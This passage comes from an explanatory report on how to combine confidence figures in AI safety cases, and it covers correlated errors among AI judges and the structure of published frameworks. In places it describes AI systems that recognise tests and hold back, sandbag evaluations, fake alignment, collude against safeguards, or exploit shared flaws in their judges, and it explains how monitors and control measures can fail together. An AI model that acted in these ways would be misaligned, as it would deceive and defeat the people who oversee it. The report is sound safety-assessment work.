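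A weighted average gives the confidence that the system will survive whichever threat arises. The claim that it could survive all of them is a conjunction, so confidence in it cannot exceed 0.8, the confidence in the weakest subclaim. The difference matters when the threat is a person, who can pick the weakest defence. The assessor's confidence in that defence is 0.8, not the average of 0.85. If the attacker can try all three routes and needs only one to work, confidence that the system will survive falls to 0.612, assuming the subclaims are independent.

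### Why the structure matters more than the inputs

The table shows what the three subclaims give under each rule.

| How the argument uses the subclaims | Rule | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Needs all; relation between them unknown | sum of doubts | at least 0.55 |
| Needs all; independent | product of confidences | 0.612 |
| Needs all; later ones depend on earlier ones | conditional chain | 0.761 |
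| Each covers one threat, and one threat will arise | weighted average | 0.85 or 0.865 |
| Needs any one; relation between them unknown | maximum | at least 0.9 |
| Needs any one; independent | product of doubts | 0.997 |

Changing the rule for combining the confidences can move the result further than refining the confidences themselves. Raising all three by five percentage points increases the product from 0.612 to 0.727, and lowering them by five points reduces it to 0.51. Leaving the confidences unchanged but switching from "needs all" to "needs any one" raises the result to 0.997. Under the "needs any one" rule, the same five-point changes put the remaining doubt at 0.075% or 0.75%, a tenfold difference, but both figures are below 1%.

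The gap between "all" and "any" remains even if we don't know whether the subclaims are independent. A conjunction is at most as probable as its least probable claim, and the probability of a disjunction is at least that of its most probable claim. For these subclaims, the conjunction's probability lies between 0.55 and 0.8 and the disjunction's between 0.9 and 1, so the ranges do not overlap.

For a mixed argument, the assessor applies the rules from the inside out. The running example needs either an incapable agent (A) or both a working monitor (M) and a prompt response by staff (R). Suppose confidence in each assumption is 0.9 and all three are independent. Confidence that M and R both hold is 0.81, so the doubt is 0.19. Multiplying this by the doubt of 0.1 in A gives 0.019, so confidence in the argument is 0.981. Treating all three assumptions as a conjunction would give 0.729, and treating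 them as a pure disjunction would give 0.999.

The breaking sets, {A, M} and {A, R}, give almost the same answer more quickly. For each set, the probability that both members are false is 0.01, so the doubt is at most 0.02. The exact figure is slightly lower because this sum counts the case where all three assumptions are false twice. The method works for any argument and shows why single points of failure add so much doubt. A breaking set with one member contributes all of that member's doubt, while a set with two independent members contributes only the product of their doubts. If the assessor cannot assume independence, the only safe figure for the running example is 0.9, the confidence in A alone.

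### A cyber misuse case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Steve Barrett and five co-authors, applies Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier method to AI. It starts from a published template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template has one branch for the claim that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, and another for the claim that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Nobody can test a model for a kind of attack nobody has thought of, so the second branch relies on noticing such attacks and withdrawing the model.

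Barrett's team expanded one fragment of the second branch, the earlier example of a developer that has seven days to withdraw a model. Each of its three steps (detection, revision and removal) has two components: an inference from evidence, and a side claim about that evidence. A seventh component is the side claim that the steps follow one another without delay. The team invented the probabilities to illustrate the method:

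| Step | Inference from evidence | Side claim | Confidence in the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Removal | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

Multiplying the three results gives about 22%, and including the last side claim, at 0.8, reduces this to 17%. The sum of doubts gives only a guaranteed minimum, which is zero here because the doubts in the three steps already add up to 1.15. If those doubts overlap as little as possible, at least one step fails in every circumstance the assessor considers possible.

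Barrett's team worried that the product assumes independence, since the same staff and budget might support all three steps. Bloomfield and Rushby later reworked the example and concluded that the 22% is exact for the three steps. The claims are already conditional, such as how quickly staff revise the safety case once monitoring has detected an attack, so the product is a chain of conditional probabilities. Barrett's team also mistakenly lists independence as an assumption of the sum of doubts, which holds however the claims are related.

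The team then asked how certain each component would have to be to give 95% confidence in the fragment. If all seven were equally certain, each would need about 99.3%. The product rule and the sum of doubts give figures within 0.02 percentage points of each other. This is because independent failures seldom coincide when doubts are small, so the result is close to the worst case, in which failures never coincide. The required confidence rises with the number of components, and an argument with 70 of them would need about 99.93% for each.

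If an argument had seven independent lines of support and any one of them was enough, each would need only about 35% confidence for the argument to reach the same 95%. But if the lines were either all true or all false, each would need 95%. Wrongly assuming independence therefore does little harm to a strong conjunctive argument but can ruin a disjunctive one.

Barrett's team thinks 99.3% would be extremely hard to achieve for claims about what people and attackers will do, and expects a complete safety case to need an even higher figure. However, they note that their fragment was purely conjunctive, and that the results might improve if several diverse arguments could support the same claim.

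In their example, monitoring might draw on both automated analysis of dark-web chat groups and intelligence shared by companies' security centres, and either source might be enough. If each source independently gave 48% confidence in detection, the two together would give 73%, and confidence in the three-step chain would rise from 22% to 33%. Even perfect detection would raise it only to 45%, because the developer would still have to revise the safety case and withdraw the model, and neither step is certain.

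Real inputs would have to come from someone's judgment, and Barrett's team tried using a language model for this. They assigned expert roles, such as economist or policy analyst, to 50 instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and had them forecast in up to five rounds, showing each instance the previous round's answers. On 100 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the site's. The panel's estimates were then 69% for the objection that serious attacks may stay undisclosed and 67% for the objection that developers have incentives not to shut a model down. These estimates varied by only five or six percentage points over ten runs.

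### The case against the numbers

Numerical estimates can help or harm decisions, and Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of each. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood "fair chance" differently, which contributed to a strategic failure. A number might have prevented the misunderstanding. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious worries about how the shuttle's O-ring seals would behave in the cold.

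*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) is the most thorough critique of quantified confidence. Most of the 12 techniques in this NASA study were supported only by a worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, altered them to see whether the answers stayed plausible, and found implausible results for nine of the 12 techniques. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for the exercise.

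In one altered example, the evidence about one of 21 hazards is almost worthless, but support for the top claim is still 0.765. Graydon and Holloway then count 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard. The system and the evidence are the same, but support for the top claim drops to 0.079.

Another technique gives 89.5% confidence that a system is safe when the assessor is 85% confident that the list of hazards is complete. If confidence in the list falls to 0.1%, confidence in safety falls only to 86.4%. A third technique can give a hazard log a very high score if two engineers check each other's work independently and keep records of their training, even when both are known to be hopelessly incompetent.

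Graydon and Holloway also object that nobody has trustworthy data on how strongly different kinds of evidence support different kinds of claims. Few of the papers they reviewed explain how to use a confidence figure to make a decision, so a reader cannot tell whether 80% confidence is enough or far too low. They found only two attempts to test a technique on people, an experiment with 31 Master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts, and neither showed that the technique gave accurate results.

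Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their own method avoids the counterexamples. Their answer about the list of hazards is convincing. They treat the completeness of the list as a side claim and multiply by their confidence in it, so confidence in safety is 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and almost zero when confidence in the list is too.

Bloomfield and Rushby's answer about how to count hazards is weaker. Suppose two subclaims have confidence of 95% and 50%, for an average of 72.5%. Splitting the first into ten subclaims of 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because arguments divide naturally and smaller pieces of evidence would deserve less confidence. A simpler defence is that the ten pieces should share the original subclaim's weight, which keeps the average at 72.5%. But this works only if assessors weight hazards by risk.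 In the papers Graydon and Holloway reviewed, the hazard weights were equal in every example that included them.

Bloomfield and Rushby's main defence is still their check for soundness, which comes before any calculation. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires assessors to have considered all credible objections so thoroughly that they are confident no remaining objection could change the decision. An assessor who applied this standard to the seven-day claim would surely reject a detection step with 48% confidence and stop there. The 22% illustrates the arithmetic, but an assessor following their method would never report it as the confidence in an acceptable argument.

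This defence deals with bad arguments that get good scores, but it doesn't test whether the scores are accurate. Graydon and Holloway propose three tests. Different analysts should get similar results from the same argument, different acceptable arguments about the same system should get similar scores, and systems with high scores should have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby report no such test. The language-model panel's steady answers would partly meet the first, but, as Graydon and Holloway point out, so would a method that always reported medium confidence.

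Graydon and Holloway conclude that nothing yet justifies relying on any of the 12 techniques to decide which critical systems to deploy. Many practitioners share their scepticism. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites interviews in which 13 of 19 practitioners had negative views of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

### What the numbers are still good for

Barrett's team and Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the absolute figures deserve little trust. They recommend using the figures to compare arguments and to test the effect of changing an input, which requires much less accuracy.

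These estimates can help decide what to investigate next. Barrett's team considers two defeaters to the seven-day claim: past attacks have gone undetected for many weeks, and managers under pressure have not always followed shutdown procedures. They suppose that refuting the first would raise confidence in the evidence for detection from 0.6 to 0.85, which would raise confidence in the whole fragment from 17% to 25%. Refuting the second would raise the figure for removal from 0.8 to 0.9, and confidence in the whole fragment to only 20%. On these figures, the first defeater is the better one to work on, even if 17% is badly wrong.

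An extra percentage point of confidence raises the total probability most when it goes to the weakest claim in a conjunction of independent claims, or to the strongest in an independent disjunction, though the strongest claim may also be the hardest to improve. In the running example, raising A from 0.9 to 0.95 lifts the total from 0.981 to 0.9905, while the same improvement to the monitor lifts it only to 0.9855.

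Calculations can also reveal an assumption that needs its own evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby model software testing with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram that records how the probability of each item depends on others. With the figures they chose, faulty software passes the tests 33% of the time. Much of the problem comes from the test oracle, the means of judging whether the software's output is right, which the original argument had assumed to be correct. Requiring a testable specification before testing begins cuts the figure to 13%. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that they made up the probabilities, but the calculation showed them that the argument needs a reason to trust the oracle.

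Confidence in an argument can also reduce the amount of testing a system needs. Bloomfield and Rushby note that an airliner's critical systems must fail no more than about once in a billion hours, which would take around 115,000 years to demonstrate by testing alone. With no other information, a run without failures gives only about an even chance of another failure-free run of the same length. If assessors start out 95% confident that the software has no critical faults, they can expect a further failure-free run about ten times as long. A safety case is meant to justify that prior confidence.

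Finally, a number for doubt helps people interpret a claim that already contains a probability. Barrett and colleagues, in their 2026 example of a robotics company, write the top claim that its coding agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. An assessor can believe this claim with more or less confidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby combine the two with a formula like the earlier one for P(safe):

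risk = confidence × (risk if the argument is right) + doubt × (risk if it is wrong).

Suppose the assessor is 95% confident in the argument and thinks the chance of harm would be 1 in 100 if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then about 6 in 10,000, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Strengthening the claim to one in a million would still leave a risk of about 5 in 10,000. The developer would do better with a weaker claim of 2 in 10,000 if the assessor could be 99% confident in the argument for it, because the overall risk would then be about 3 in 10,000.

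## When separate lines of argument share an assumption

The developer in the running example has two lines of argument for the claim that an AI agent will not leak customers' data. Either the agent cannot do it (A), or a monitor would flag any attempt (M) and staff would respond in time (R). With 90% confidence in each assumption, confidence in the argument came to 0.981. That figure depends on the assumptions being independent, which they may not be if the developer's confidence in them comes from the same source.

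Suppose it comes from tests. In a simulated company, the developer told the agent to steal customer records, and it failed, which supports A. The developer also had the agent try to smuggle out smaller amounts of data, and the monitor flagged every attempt, which supports M. Both inferences need another assumption:

- **E**: tests reveal the model's real behaviour.

If the agent recognizes tests and holds back, E is false. Its failure to steal the records is then weak evidence of what it can do, and the monitor's success against half-hearted attempts is weak evidence that it would catch a serious one. Written out in full, the argument is

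E ∧ (A ∨ (M ∧ R)).

The original argument had no single point of failure, but now E is one because it belongs to both sufficient sets, {E, A} and {E, M, R}. The old breaking sets, {A, M} and {A, R}, still apply. Any assumption that belongs to every sufficient set is a single point of failure, however many lines of argument the author offers. Engineers call the equivalent in a machine a common-cause failure.

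If confidence in E is 0.9, and confidence in each of the others is 0.9 provided that E is true, confidence in the argument is 0.9 × 0.981, or about 0.883. Doubt rises about sixfold, from 1.9% to 11.7%. More evidence for A, M or R can't raise confidence above 0.9, and neither can another line of argument that relies on the same tests. A third line with 0.9 confidence, provided that E is true, would raise the total only from 0.883 to 0.898.

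If the original 0.9 for A and M already allowed for misleading tests, the assessor should not multiply by another 0.9, because that would count the same doubt twice. Suppose instead that overall confidence in each stays at 0.9, and that a 5% chance of misleading tests accounts for half of the doubt. Confidence in A and in M is then about 0.947 when the tests are good, and confidence in the whole argument is 0.943. The doubt in the argument has tripled because part of it is now shared, even though no single assumption has become more doubtful.

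A shared assumption does little harm when it is almost certain. At 99.9% confidence in E, confidence in the argument is still 0.980. Otherwise, the developer can look for a different kind of evidence for one of the lines. For example, engineers might give the agent only one outgoing channel and check what the monitor blocks on it, without relying on the agent's behaviour in tests. The argument then becomes (E ∧ A) ∨ (M ∧ R), and confidence rises to 0.964, even though the inability line is as doubtful as before.

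In Google DeepMind's scheming case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the arguments about stealth and situational awareness both depend on evaluations, so sandbagging could undercut both at once, even though they look like alternatives.

### A proof and a test of the same software

Safety engineers studied this problem in protection software long before AI developers met it. Bloomfield and Littlewood consider two statistical legs, each of which would give 90% confidence in a claim if its assumption were true. Each assumption has a 10% chance of being false, so either leg alone gives 81%. The value of using both depends on how often the two assumptions are false together:

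| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence from both legs |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% | 89.1% |
| 0% | 90% |

The calculation gives at most 90% because it is deliberately cautious and counts two sound legs as no better than one. At the other extreme, where the assumptions are always false together, the second leg adds nothing.

Collecting more evidence for a single line of argument doesn't remove doubt about its assumptions either. If a test would give 99% confidence when its assumption holds, but the assessor is only 99% sure of that assumption, the total doubt is about 2% rather than 1%. More testing of the same kind can't bring it below the 1% that comes from the assumption.

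Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a fuller model of the argument that combines a proof with a test. The claim is again that the software fails less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and the evidence is a successful proof and 4,602 tests without a failure. The oracle that judges the test results may be wrong, and so may the specification behind the proof. An error in one makes an error in the other more likely.

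Littlewood and Wright represent all this as a Bayesian network and derive a formula for the remaining doubt. They pessimistically assume that a wrong oracle never reports a failure and that any program passes a proof against a wrong specification.

In the most encouraging example, the doubt is 0.12 after the proof alone, 0.12 after the tests alone, and 0.045 after both, so the second leg removes almost two-thirds of the doubt left by the first. An assessor who multiplied the two doubts would get 0.014, which is about three times too low. Much of the gap arises because multiplying counts the assessor's favourable starting opinion twice. With these inputs, the doubt before either leg is only about 0.20, and each leg is fairly weak evidence that lowers it to 0.12.

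The example is also more favourable than it looks. Littlewood and Wright describe a positive relationship between the correctness of the specification and that of the oracle, but their printed probabilities imply a negative one. In those figures, the oracle is right 71% of the time when the specification is wrong and only 38% of the time when the specification is right, which few engineers would believe. By the same formula, the doubt after both legs is 0.069 if the correctness of the specification and that of the oracle are unrelated, and 0.091 if they are positively related as described.

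In another example, the specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being right, but their errors are positively correlated, so the chance that both are wrong is 10%, compared with 4% if the errors were independent. The tests alone leave a doubt of 0.074, and adding the proof lowers it only to 0.062. With independent errors, the formula would give 0.066 for the tests alone and 0.032 for the tests and proof together, so the proof would roughly halve the doubt.

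### When good results lower confidence

Good test results can make a reasonable person less confident in a claim. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, an assessor starts 99.6% sure of the claim, sees 17,921 tests without a failure, and ends up 66.8% sure.

The assessor had expected good but imperfect software, with a likely failure rate of about four in 10,000. At that rate, the tests would have produced around seven failures. Because they produced none, the probability that the oracle was wrong, and so was missing failures, rose from under 1% to 47%. In this model, a wrong oracle often goes with a wrong specification, and a wrong specification often goes with bad software, so confidence in the software fell too.

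Adding a second line of argument can also lower confidence. In another example, an assessor starts with 80% confidence. The proof alone raises it to 96.6% and the tests alone raise it to 99.96%, but the two together raise it to only 96.7%. The assessor thought the program was very unlikely to be faultless. A flawed program would almost certainly fail a proof against a correct specification, but any program would pass against a wrong one. A successful proof therefore suggests that the specification is wrong, and the assessor loses much of the confidence gained from the tests.

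Two legs of an argument can give less confidence than one of them alone, unlike a plant's two shutdown channels, which together are at least as reliable as the better channel.

Littlewood and Wright used numerical search to find such cases, and they admit that some of the inputs look unrealistic, such as near-certainty that a specification is correct. They leave open whether real experts would ever hold such beliefs. But it is easy to imagine the same mechanism in AI testing. Suppose similar agents misbehave in about 1% of tests, and a new one never misbehaves in 10,000 tests. It may be much safer than the others, or it may have recognized the tests. An assessor who finds the second explanation more plausible should become less confident in E, and therefore in both of the developer's lines of argument.

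### Independence as an assumption

Because so much depends on independence, an assessor can treat it as one more assumption and give it a probability. Bloomfield and Rushby do this in the example about unreachable code, where 95% confidence in testing and 90% in static analysis combine to give 99.5%. Multiplying by 90% confidence that the two methods are diverse enough lowers this to 89.5%.

This is too harsh if independence is the only thing in doubt, because the assessor still has the 95% from the tests. Weighting the two possibilities gives

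0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.9905,

or about 99.1%. The remaining doubt is just under 1%, compared with 10.5% by Bloomfield and Rushby's calculation. As long as the 95% takes account of everything the static analysis found, no amount of dependence can push the combined figure below it.

The 89.5% would be correct for a different doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby's side claim is the broader one that the two subclaims are enough, and its conditions might include that engineers applied both methods to the version of the program that the system will run. If they used an old version, the assessor can't rely on either result. This condition would be a shared assumption like E, and multiplying by the confidence in it would be right, provided that the 95% and the 90% did not already allow for it.

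Independence is also a matter of degree. Statisticians often measure it by correlation, which is zero when failures are unrelated and one when they always coincide. If we have 95% confidence in one argument and 90% in another, the chance that both fail is 0.5% at a correlation of zero, 1.2% at 0.1 and 2.5% at 0.3. That is a fivefold increase from a correlation that many people would call weak.

The effect is far larger when there are many lines of support. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they always coincide, it is one in ten. Even a 1% chance of some event that defeats all ten would raise the chance of joint failure to at least 1%, a hundred million times the figure for independent failures.

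### Which alignment techniques fail together

Dung and Mai's example is about defence in depth, the policy of stacking several protections in the hope that one will hold if others fail. They ask whether well-known methods for aligning AI systems would fail for the same reasons. They consider seven conditions, each of which would give some techniques a non-negligible chance of failing:

- **cost**: developers are unable or unwilling to pay for safety, including in lost performance;
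- **capability**: AI systems become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps;
- **deception**: systems start pretending to be aligned early in training;
- **collusion**: AI systems work together to undermine a safeguard;
- **emergent misalignment**: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many other areas;
- **evaluation**: judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it;
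- **generalization**: systems behave well in training but dangerously in new circumstances.

Their table gives the following picture.

| Technique | May fail because of | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: people rate the model's outputs | capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalization | |
| AI feedback: a model rates outputs by written principles | the same five, plus collusion | |
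| Weak-to-strong generalization: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | the same five, plus collusion | |
| Debate: two models argue in front of a human judge | capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalization | cost |
| Representation engineering: researchers find and alter concepts inside a model | deception, generalization | |
| Scientist AI: a system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | cost | capability, collusion |
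| Iterated amplification: people split tasks among weak AIs, then train a stronger one on the results | cost, generalization | |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization are the easiest techniques to adopt. Dung and Mai explain that all three fit into the standard process of training a model on a large body of text and then adjusting it with feedback. They are also the most alike. Any of five conditions could make all three fail, so a developer who combines them gets much less protection than one might expect from three techniques.

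They think debate and representation engineering complement each other well. Debate might expose a deceptive model that could fool representation engineering, and representation engineering does not depend on the honesty of two debaters or on a human's ability to judge them. But according to the table, both techniques fail if good behaviour in training does not carry over to new circumstances. The assumption that it does carry over is closely related to E, and its failure would threaten six of the seven techniques.

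Dung and Mai's table is inconsistent with their text in several places. They mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in the table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. They mark the effect of capability on Scientist AI as unclear in the table, but call it a failure mode in the text. They also list generalization as a key weakness of representation engineering but leave it out when they compare that technique with debate, which makes the two look more complementary than they are.

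Representation engineering and Scientist AI are the only pair that shares no definite failure mode in either the table or the detailed discussion of each technique. Even this pair may offer little redundancy in practice. Scientist AI's main weakness is that developers may decide it costs too much, which would leave them with only representation engineering. Dung and Mai also doubt that Scientist AI would combine easily with current methods, and want experiments to test this.

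Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it contains no measurements. Two techniques with the same weakness may not fail on the same occasion, and the table does not show how likely any of the conditions is, so it is best read as a list of possible shared assumptions. The table also covers only methods for aligning a model, not monitoring or safety evaluations, which might fail for different reasons.

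Such checks are worthwhile, as research on two other safeguards shows. Researchers had proposed "unlearning", which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to training the model to refuse dangerous requests. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) cites later work that found the two functionally similar.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

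Researchers can measure shared errors when they know the right answers. These measurements matter for safety cases because developers increasingly use AI models to judge other models, and agreement among several judges may look like independent confirmation.

The largest of these studies, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared the answers of more than 350 models. It counted only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models will often agree simply because both are right. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, the pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

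Models from the same company shared more errors on both leaderboards, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another method. Their measure of similarity is zero when two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and one when they agree completely. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, compared each model with others in its band from different developers, and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes.

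Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. Judges tended to give higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. A large model from Alibaba's Qwen family scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a larger Llama model from Meta at 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. A judge from another company may therefore not give an independent opinion. They caution that they found a correlation and did not show that similarity causes the higher marks.

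Later studies express the problem as a number of "effective votes". If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their opinions is worth as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. With an average correlation of 0.4, even a thousand judges would be worth no more than two and a half.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with an expected fewer than one if their errors had been independent.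 When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence.

Choosing judges from different developers barely helped. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Disputed answers may account for some of the overlap, but on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

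Other panels give similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. In 28% of simulated comparisons, treating the judges' votes as independent produced a statistically significant result that a more careful test did not support. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic product labelling, 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Choosing models from different families made more difference in that study, where the error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. The panel also outperformed every individual judge, which Kohli's panel did not do convincingly on any dataset. A panel can therefore be useful even when it provides much less evidence than its size suggests.

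### Forecasts and estimates

Some safety arguments use probabilities estimated by an AI model. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 questions that had already been resolved, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This figure probably overstates their shared misjudgment, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (one for "yes", zero for "no"). Three forecasters who put every probability near 50% would all have errors near −0.5 when the answer was "yes" and +0.5 when it was "no", so their errors would correlate strongly even if they shared no mistaken belief. A clearer sign of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

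Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, examined what happens when many copies of one model estimate a quantity. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 mostly small models. They split each error into a part shared by all of a model's answers to a question and a part that varied from answer to answer. Averaging can remove only the varying part, and the shared part accounted for about 91% of the variance.

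Because copies of the same model shared an error, a team of 30 reduced the typical error of a single copy by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers to each question had been independent and unbiased, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of the copies' answers by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. Mixing five models of similar accuracy helped a little more, though no mixture beat the best model.

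The panel of 50 GPT-4o-mini instances in the earlier cyber misuse example gave estimates that varied little between runs, but copies of one model can give steady answers and still share a large error. The panel's good calibration on past questions is better evidence of accuracy, because it was measured against actual outcomes.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that such an outside comparison is necessary. Suppose every judge overrates confident-sounding answers by the same amount. The scores would be the same if confident answers really were that much better. Without further assumptions, no analysis of the scores, or of how much the judges disagree, can distinguish the two cases. The assessor needs an anchor, such as a program that can check an answer. An anchor can also mislead, because its random errors look like an error that all the judges share.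 Afrin and Shihab therefore suggest comparing the judges with two anchors whose errors are unrelated.

### What carries over to safety evaluation

These studies mostly concern quiz questions, comparisons of sentences, product labels and forecasts. They do not show how often several AI judges would miss the same sign that a model is dangerous. Most of the models tested are well behind the best current ones. The finding that more capable models share more errors gives some reason to expect this problem in newer models, but the trend may not continue.

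A developer who has measured 2.2 effective votes on a panel of judges can't calculate the chance that all of them are wrong by raising one judge's error rate to the power of 2.2. Kohli's nine judges were each wrong about 32% of the time. Two independent judges with that error rate would both be wrong on about 10.5% of items, but all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on only 5.1%. The formula for effective votes describes how well averaging reduces error, while a safety argument that needs only one judge to notice a problem depends on how often all of them miss it.

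Safety evaluation may also be harder than these tests, which use ordinary quiz questions, because a model can learn to exploit its judges. In Afrin and Shihab's analysis, a system produces many candidate answers and the judges choose the one with the highest average score. Averaging cancels many of the errors that only one judge makes, but an error all the judges share helps a bad answer win. The winning score can then overstate the answer's quality, and the possible overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates.

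However, the lines of argument in a safety case can differ from one another more than two language models do. A capability test and a physical restriction on an agent's network access, for example, could fail for very different reasons. The measurements apply most directly to claims that several AI judges agreed or that several AI monitors will back each other up, and much less to a combination of different kinds of evidence.

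A developer can measure the overlap in its own evaluations by planting known examples of dangerous behaviour and counting how often every judge misses the same one. By the same arithmetic used in software testing, if at least one judge catches each of 4,603 planted examples, the developer can be 99% confident that the joint miss rate is below one in 1,000. This holds only if the examples are independent and resemble the behaviour the judges would meet in real use, so the developer still has to justify an assumption much like E.

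## How published safety case frameworks are built

Much of the later work on AI safety cases builds on three frameworks from 2024. Clymer and colleagues published a general one in March, and Buhl and colleagues sketched a simpler one in October. In November, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) covered one type of risk, cyberattacks, in much more detail.

In all three, the developer lists the *risk pathways*, meaning the routes by which the system could contribute to serious harm, and argues that each one is closed. This suggests a hypothesis about their structure. Across pathways, the argument should be conjunctive, because one open pathway is enough for harm. Within a pathway, it can be disjunctive, because the developer might show that the system is unable to do the harm (I), that safeguards would stop it (S) or that the system is trustworthy enough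 not to try (T). If C stands for "the list of pathways is complete", an argument over n pathways has the form

C ∧ (I₁ ∨ S₁ ∨ T₁) ∧ … ∧ (Iₙ ∨ Sₙ ∨ Tₙ).

All three frameworks are conjunctive across pathways. Only Clymer and colleagues offer alternatives within a pathway, and their alternatives overlap more than the formula implies.

### Alternatives within a pathway

Clymer and colleagues describe six steps for building a safety case. The developer first describes everything it wants to deploy, including the models, the software around them and the staff who oversee them. It breaks "no catastrophe" down into specific outcomes to rule out, such as the escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from the company's servers. It justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders cannot steal the weights. It then divides the deployment into subsystems,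 such as one agent and the models that watch it. It argues that no subsystem would cause any of the listed outcomes by itself. Finally, it argues that the subsystems would not cause them together. If the developer misses a single outcome, subsystem or dangerous interaction, the claim that the deployment will not cause a catastrophe is unsupported.

The alternatives appear when the developer examines a single subsystem. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that would withdraw all its AI systems after catching one serious attempt to cause a catastrophe. Under that policy, a catastrophe happens only if a system makes a competent attempt and an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. The developer can argue against either condition. To show that no competent attempt will happen, it can start with inability, then fall back on control and finally on trustworthiness. To show that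 no attempt would succeed before the developer catches one, it can use inability or control. Deference to AI advisers can support any of these claims.

They also give a short rule that a system is probably safe if it cannot copy itself and survive on the internet, or if its weights are secure and the developer monitors what the system does on the company's servers well enough. This rule has the same form as the running example, A ∨ (M ∧ R), so it also has no single point of failure.

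However, Clymer and colleagues think only some kinds of argument can close a pathway alone. They rate an argument "strong" if it could bring the risk below an acceptable level on its own, and "moderate" if it could do so only in combination with others. Inability and control arguments can be strong. They give two main templates for arguing that a model is trustworthy. One is to argue that the model is not merely pretending to be aligned, which they rate only moderate. The other involves trying to read the model's beliefs from its internal workings, and its rating depends on the method.

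The alternatives also share assumptions. Control and trustworthiness arguments both start from the premise that the weights are secure, since a thief could run the model without its safeguards or retrain it. If W stands for secure weights, a pathway has the form

I ∨ (W ∧ (S ∨ T)).

Its breaking sets are {I, W} and {I, S, T}. Once the model becomes capable of the harm, I is false, and the argument fails if W is also false, even if the developer has excellent safeguards and a trustworthy model.

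Buhl and colleagues' sketch gives only one way to reach its conclusion. They describe an argument as a hierarchy of claims that "collectively imply" that the safety objectives have been met. In their example, the claim is that a widely available model could not cause catastrophic harm even if it tried. They break this claim into capability "red lines", and crossing any one of them defeats the argument. The example also includes an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to staff, but the argument is about inability, so this monitoring does not provide a second way to reach the conclusion.

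They expect developers of more dangerous systems to argue from safeguards or trustworthiness. The kinds of argument are therefore alternatives over time, and a new safety case replaces one that no longer works. The sketch includes margins for some additional training and for a year of expected improvements in prompting and *scaffolding*, the software that helps a model use tools and carry out long tasks. The developer has to write a new safety case once the system exceeds these margins.

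### The cyber template, step by step

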